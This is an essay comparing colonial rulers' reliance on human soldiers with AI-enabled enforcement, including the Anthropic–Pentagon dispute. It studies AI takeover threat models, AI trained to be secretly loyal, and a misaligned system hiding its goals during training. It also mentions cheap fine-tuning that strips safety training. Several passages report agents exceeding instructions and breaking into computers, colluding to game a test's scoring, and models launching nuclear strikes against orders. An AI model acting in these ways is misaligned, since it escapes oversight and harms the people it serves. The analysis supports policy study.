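Davidson and colleagues expect pressure, especially in the armed forces, to build systems that obey the law, and they do not expect machines to be slavishly loyal to a leader by default. In one of their scenarios, a head of state pushes for robot soldiers that obey him, at a time of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. In some situations the robots carry out illegal orders, including ones that help him stage a coup.

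The few people who matter might also work for a company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced AI systems will exist first inside the firms that develop them, where outsiders know little about how anyone uses them. They worry that people there could build up power unnoticed. Davidson and colleagues describe a hypothetical chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and those successors eventually design the army's weapons.

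Portugal and France are probably the most relevant colonial cases here. The Lisbon coup of 1974 was led by officers within reach of the capital, not by African soldiers. A ruler who used machines for enforcement would have less to fear from a mutiny in a distant garrison and more from people like these officers.

A government that relied on machines would also lose a protection against coups. In Algiers in 1961, conscripts helped to defeat the generals' coup by refusing to cooperate with it. Machines might have obeyed whichever general had the codes. Davidson and colleagues cite the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who found that soldiers often refuse to help with coups. They also note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so an attacker would not need to control every machine.

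A sensible ruler might therefore hesitate to automate his army. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably" decide to replace human operators, because AI is faster, perhaps cheaper and free of human limitations. That prediction is too strong, since generals and presidents also care about keeping control. But wartime needs can outweigh that concern, as they did when the Indian Army stopped limiting its number of Indian officers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a similar pressure today. Enemies can jam the link between a drone and its human pilot, which gives commanders a reason to do without the pilot.

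### An AI system that needs human enforcers

Suppose instead that an AI system had gained control of a government but had no robots able to police the streets. Much like the British in India, it would be an outsider that had to govern through local people. It would have to pay and supply them, and persuade them that its rule would last.

The AI system might even be in a weaker position than the British, because it would have no metropolitan troops. With M at zero and 200,000 local enforcers, r − d would have to be at least 0.75, instead of 0.55, to supply the 150,000 men in the example. If 80 per cent of the local men obeyed and 5 per cent defected, a colonial ruler would have 40,000 men to spare and the AI system would have none.

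People might well agree to serve an AI ruler. The Algerian harkis and the Kenyan Home Guard served foreign rulers for wages, land, protection or revenge, without necessarily wanting those rulers to stay. If orders came through human officers, many people might not even know they were serving an AI.

An AI system could also have advantages that no viceroy had. It might watch each policeman closely enough to guess who would refuse first, which commanders in Granovetter's model don't know. It could also mislead the men about what the others are doing. In a scenario from Davidson and colleagues, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of an army uses, and it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Soldiers who act on what they believe their comrades are doing would be very vulnerable to such a message.

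MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might make binding promises that last indefinitely. Few Indian officials would have believed a British promise to stay for another 15 or 20 years. An AI ruler might recruit more easily if people could verify its promises.

These advantages would reduce the men's leverage over the AI system ruling them without removing it, because they could still resign, shirk or sell information to its opponents. The system would have a strong reason to replace them with machines as soon as it could, so its dependence on them might be temporary.

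### An AI system that directs its own machines

If an AI system directed its own robots and drones, no person would have to carry out the ruler's orders to use force. The r in the original formula would have no meaning, because there would be no separate soldier who could refuse. The population might still fight the machines, but it could not win them over by appealing to kinship or offering a pension.

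MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a system whose goals conflicted with human interests could behave well during training in order to gain power later. By the time anyone found out, it might have copied itself and compromised the means of shutting it down. They cite a survey that asked more than 2,500 AI researchers for their opinions about systems that did not yet exist. Just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

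Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control without anyone seizing power. Politicians might come to rely on AI systems to advise on, draft and carry out laws, until elections no longer decided much. Each step might look like an improvement, with less crime and better public services.

A human ruler could also lose power to the machines he used to win it. In *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the Forethought report on LessWrong, one reader argued that anyone who used AI to stage a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the means of seizing power and could not easily use other people to control it. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that such a coup might succeed only until the AI systems took power for themselves. British commanders had kept European regiments and most of the artillery to guard against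 their own Indian troops, but a plotter who had replaced people with machines would have no similar safeguard.

An AI ruler might consist of many systems with different goals. Some might then refuse to cooperate with others, and something like r would return. The population would benefit only if one side happened to need its help.

### How good is the evidence for these predictions?

The historical part of the argument is better supported than the forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' taxes and military service. They also cite "rentier states", which live mainly on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This is useful evidence about taxation, but rentier states still have to spend part of that income on keeping their armies loyal, so they do not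 show what happens when a ruler needs no human soldiers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a well-known theory of how rulers depend on their coalitions, and Davidson and colleagues cite similar work on autocrats. Davidson and colleagues also cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Two senior officials resigned instead of obeying, but the next in line fired the prosecutor, so their refusal hurt Nixon mainly through the public anger that followed.

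The colonial record suggests that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders was a weaker check than Davidson and colleagues imply when they call it "a crucial check on power" throughout history. Colonial soldiers, policemen and guards often carried out brutal orders, as in Bombay in 1946 and at Hola in 1959. Some men refused on grounds of conscience, including some of the constables at Listowel. More often, men hesitated because of pay, fear or doubts about who would govern next, and rulers held back because they could not be sure the men would obey.

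This weakens the moral side of the argument but strengthens its main conclusion. Designers might be able to build a machine that rejects unlawful orders, but they could hardly give it a family in the next village or a pension to lose. If those were the main reasons soldiers were unreliable, a ruler would gain a good deal by replacing soldiers with machines.

The agreement between the three works is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the other two, and Davidson and colleagues thank MacAskill for his comments. All three also assume that AI will become much more capable and that governments will rely on it for work people now do. The colonial cases provide evidence about whether perfect obedience would have been enough, but not about those assumptions.

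### Would machines have saved the empires?

Perfect obedience would have made very little difference in Algeria. In the earlier example, a defection rate of one in 20 left France with the equivalent of 180,000 loyal Algerians. With no defectors, it would have had 200,000. Since France also had about 400,000 other troops, its total force would have grown by roughly 3 per cent. De Gaulle had other reasons for offering self-determination, and a few more loyal auxiliaries would not have changed them.

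In Kenya the British had already won the war. The scandal at Hola arose because guards followed orders, and machines carrying out the same plan would also have killed the prisoners. In both colonies, the reasons for leaving would have remained even if the local forces had been completely loyal.

Machines could also have replaced metropolitan troops. Officers worn out by repeated tours in Africa overthrew the Portuguese government. If machines had done most of the fighting, the government might have avoided that coup, but it would still have had to pay for three wars.

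With machines, Britain could have avoided sending India the large troop reinforcements that Cripps thought the British public would not accept. It would still have had to break its 1942 promise and govern without the help of any major Indian party.

Britain might have gained most from automated enforcement in Ireland. Machines would not have resigned from the Royal Irish Constabulary under a boycott, or burned Balbriggan in revenge for an officer's death. Without such reprisals, the government would probably have kept more support among moderates. But better policing would not have settled how much independence Ireland should have.

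Rulers also needed more from the population than soldiers and police. Indians collected the taxes and ran the railways, and Wavell worried that provincial ministers would resign and leave him with nobody to govern their provinces. A drone that breaks up a picket line cannot do the strikers' jobs. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI workers could replace strikers too, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to draw more of their revenue from AI and less from citizens' work. To do without the population's cooperation in this way, rulers would have to automate much of the economy and administration, which is a far bigger change than automating an army.

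The colonial comparison may also understate how useful machines would be to a ruler. Britain, France and Portugal could survive as states without their colonies, and their governments could decide that a colony was no longer worth holding. A dictator facing his own people has nowhere to withdraw to, so he may accept losses that de Gaulle would not. He may also have fewer critics beyond his reach. The MPs who attacked the British government over Hola were in no danger from the camp's guards, but people who objected to a machine police force at home would have to live under it.

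## Could anything take the place of a soldier's refusal?

Armies and police forces have automated parts of their work, but no government yet controls its population mainly with machines. As long as a ruler needs many soldiers and police, they can refuse him. If he comes to need very few, the population would have to find some other check on him.

### How much enforcement do machines do now?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many armed drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot chooses the target. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that some drones have already chosen their own targets in war. Their claim is hard to check because public information often doesn't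 show how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

Remotely piloted aircraft can need many people to operate. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. The small drones that both sides fly in Ukraine need far fewer, but they still need skilled pilots. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by drug cartels in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to the cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. The paper concludes that human skill, not AI, has so far spread from one conflict to another.

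AI is doing more of the planning. Defence contractors sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to attack a target, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Fox News reports in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the US military has used AI in its war with Iran and says that people make the final decisions. The value of those decisions depends on how much time people have to make them. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each AI-suggested target. The Israeli military disputed this account.

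Police robots are further behind. Most carry cameras or deal with suspected bombs while an officer steers them from a distance. Police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive on such a robot in 2016, but officers made the decision and steered the robot. Surveillance is probably the most automated part of police work, because software can compare millions of faces, but a person still has to make the arrest.

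### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best-known study of whether this kind of surveillance works is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, local authorities bought noticeably more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras.

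It was harder to tell whether the purchases prevented further unrest, because the police buy software where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest and which officials can't control. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that normally encouraged protest led to less unrest than elsewhere.

The result is suggestive, but the economists acknowledged that they could not estimate the software's effect directly. A city that bought more cameras may also have trained its police better. News reports miss protests that the police stopped early or that censors hid.

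Evidence since then is mixed. In November 2022, cameras did not deter people in many Chinese cities, some of the most closely watched in the world, from protesting against Covid controls. Police then traced many of the protesters, partly through their phones, and visited or called them, and the protests died down. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, but the virus was spreading despite them and the economy was suffering, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed.

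Surveillance of this kind could weaken soldiers' leverage without replacing any soldiers. Soldiers can only refuse to fire on a crowd if one gathers. In the earlier example, the ruler needed 150,000 men, so r − d had to be at least 0.55. If cameras let him manage with 100,000, r − d would only have to be at least 0.30. He could then keep control with a much less loyal army.

### Which people would a ruler still need?

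Someone would have to direct the machines, and the ruler could choose these operators carefully. Suppose 200 operators could run machines equal to the 200,000 local soldiers. Even if 99% of those soldiers would have refused a brutal order, 2,000 would have obeyed, ten times the number the ruler now needs. He would still have to identify them, and Auchinleck found it very hard to tell what his officers were thinking. But 200 people are much easier to pay and watch than 200,000.

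Operators also don't have to live among the people they control. American crews flew drones over Afghanistan from Nevada, where their families didn't depend on Afghan shopkeepers who might refuse to serve them. Mechanics usually have to be closer to the machines, but a ruler could house them on guarded bases or bring them from abroad.

The people who make the chips are more numerous but further away. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. It depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Workers at these companies have little reason to know or care what is happening to a distant population. Their governments might stop exports to a ruler they disliked, but the chips he already had would keep working, so this would mainly prevent him from expanding his forces.

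Power workers are closer to the colonial policeman, because they live among the ruled and a ruler can't easily replace them. In May 1974 Protestants in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared office. Workers in the power stations cut the electricity supply, and the British army lacked the technicians to run the stations itself. The government fell after two weeks. But such a strike also cuts off hospitals and homes, and a ruler could give his data centres and bases their own generators.

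Staff at AI companies have refused military work before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. The employees changed what Google did until February 2025, when it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

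A shortage of people might also encourage a government to automate, and would surely have tempted Wavell, who was running out of British officials in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that fragile states in long wars may use AI for intelligence, coordination and decisions because they have lost the staff to do the work. They consider this speculative, and think the effect could be small or even reversed if AI only helps the remaining officials.

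### What happened when Anthropic refused?

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

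On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk", or possibly use an emergency law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and within hours its rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

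Anthropic told an appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of its refusal, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But refusing gave it less control than a soldier has. A soldier can refuse when he hears the order, while Anthropic could refuse only during contract negotiations, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot see what the military asks Claude, and cannot alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The limits in the contract were promises by the customer that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

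The government could not replace Claude immediately either. In March the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Trump had allowed six months to phase it out. During that time, a company that could switch off its model would have had real power over a war.

That possibility is the best argument for the government's side. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful uses of a system the military relies on. Amodei is unelected, and a few executives who could disable an army would be dangerous too.

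The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions would have barely limited it, and it was mainly objecting to a supplier's right to set them. But a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does, and the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) told the appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance.

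The courts have disagreed, partly because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

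### Could an AI system do the refusing?

If companies and their staff can't refuse an order when it is given, perhaps the machine could. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break certain important laws, even when their users tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever commands them and indifferent to the law, and think these are most dangerous when governments use them.

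In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the values it tries to train into its AI model, Claude. Anthropic notes there that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person is gaining it by a fair process, is still accountable to courts, elections or the press, and is acting openly.

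The colonial cases suggest that a machine that obeyed the law would not have burned Balbriggan or, presumably, beaten prisoners to death at Hola. But colonial governments also made the law. It was legal to arrest the leaders of Congress in August 1942 and to order the Garhwal Rifles into the lorries at Peshawar, and such machines would have carried out both orders. They would have prevented some of the atrocities that turned opinion against colonial rule. But rulers would also have had less reason to be cautious, because they would no longer have doubted that their forces would carry out lawful orders.

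A machine that judged legitimacy might have refused more orders, but it would have had to decide whether British rule in India was legitimate, and Churchill and Nehru disagreed about that. If it judged wrongly, it might refuse to help an elected government put down a coup. Anthropic reserves its absolute prohibition for extreme and flagrant cases and leaves the rest to Claude's judgement, so it is hard to predict what Claude would do in a case like India's.

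A more basic objection is that whoever trains a system can train the refusal out of it. In 2023 the researchers Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, by training it on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to change from outside, but a government with its own copy of a model could alter it far more freely. An engineer might be able to retrain a machine army in days, whereas the British spent decades after 1857 changing which soldiers they recruited and how they organised them.

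Anthropic's constitution does not prevent this and partly depends on it. Anthropic asks Claude to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by people with proper authority, because the company might have given it bad values by mistake. Claude may object but should not lie or sabotage the work. The constitution also does not fully apply to some models Anthropic trains for special purposes.

Governments also tend to treat a refusal as a fault. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, staff at the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. The military tests each new model before approving it, so it would probably find most refusals before the model was in use.

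In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complained that, on the majority's reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic was describing a ruling it wanted to overturn. But if its description is right, a company that built a refusal into a military system on principle could face the same exclusion as one that meant to sabotage the system.

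Developers could avoid this by hiding the refusal, but a hidden refusal is a backdoor. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it protected the public or served the company, and the last section described how secret loyalties might help someone seize power. A refusal the public can inspect seems safer. A government could still remove it, but would need engineers to do so, and they might tell others.

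### Disobedience is not sympathy

AI systems already disobey, which might seem to offer the ruled some hope. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers during security tests. In one incident, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and joined the same attack. It seems machines can follow one another into disobedience, somewhat as the crews did in Bombay harbour.

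But none of these agents appears to have acted out of sympathy for anyone. The attack by hundreds of agents seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Earlier simulations are more disturbing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes experiments in which researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Some of the models escalated conflicts suddenly and unpredictably, and in a later set of experiments some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Disobedience of this kind would not have helped the rioters in Bombay.

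A soldier's reasons for refusing, such as relatives in the crowd, tend to connect him with other people. Even a man who only wanted better pay could be won over by an opponent who promised it. The opposition can't win over a faulty machine, and the fault is as likely to make it attack a crowd it wasn't ordered to attack as to make it spare one it was.

Unreliable machines could still make a ruler cautious, but he could respond by hiring better engineers. He would have no reason to make concessions to the population unless he needed to keep it quiet while the engineers worked. By contrast, Auchinleck could reduce the danger of a mutiny only by giving Indian soldiers, and the public that sympathised with the INA, some of what they wanted.

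### Laws that keep people in command

Governments could instead require people to stay in control of the use of force. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026)).

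The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out. About 100 countries supported binding rules at a conference in Geneva that November, but the members settled for two more years of work on an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects nobody can predict.

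Even a binding agreement might do little for people whose ruler uses machines to enforce orders. The convention covers armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment excludes riots and similar disturbances. Unless countries gave a new agreement a wider scope, a government that sent autonomous drones against a crowd like those in Calcutta in 1946 might not be breaking it. Human rights law and the country's own laws would still apply, but the ruler might control the courts.

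Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors under a 1987 nuclear treaty had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, which they could do by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for AI, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't could differ only in their software, which the owner could change after the inspectors left.

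A requirement for human control also does little to specify which humans must have it. One loyal officer who approves every strike would satisfy it, and so would the 200 operators in the example. The rule would usefully give the courts someone to hold responsible, but a ruler would depend on his soldiers about as little as if the machines acted without human approval.

A law meant to preserve something like a soldier's refusal would have to require many people to take part in each use of force at home, give them time to think, and protect them legally if they said no. It would also have to require that they come from the population they policed. The British in India mostly did the opposite, posting men far from home. A government that wanted its enforcers to be able to refuse would have to give up that protection against refusal while voters or courts could still make it do so.
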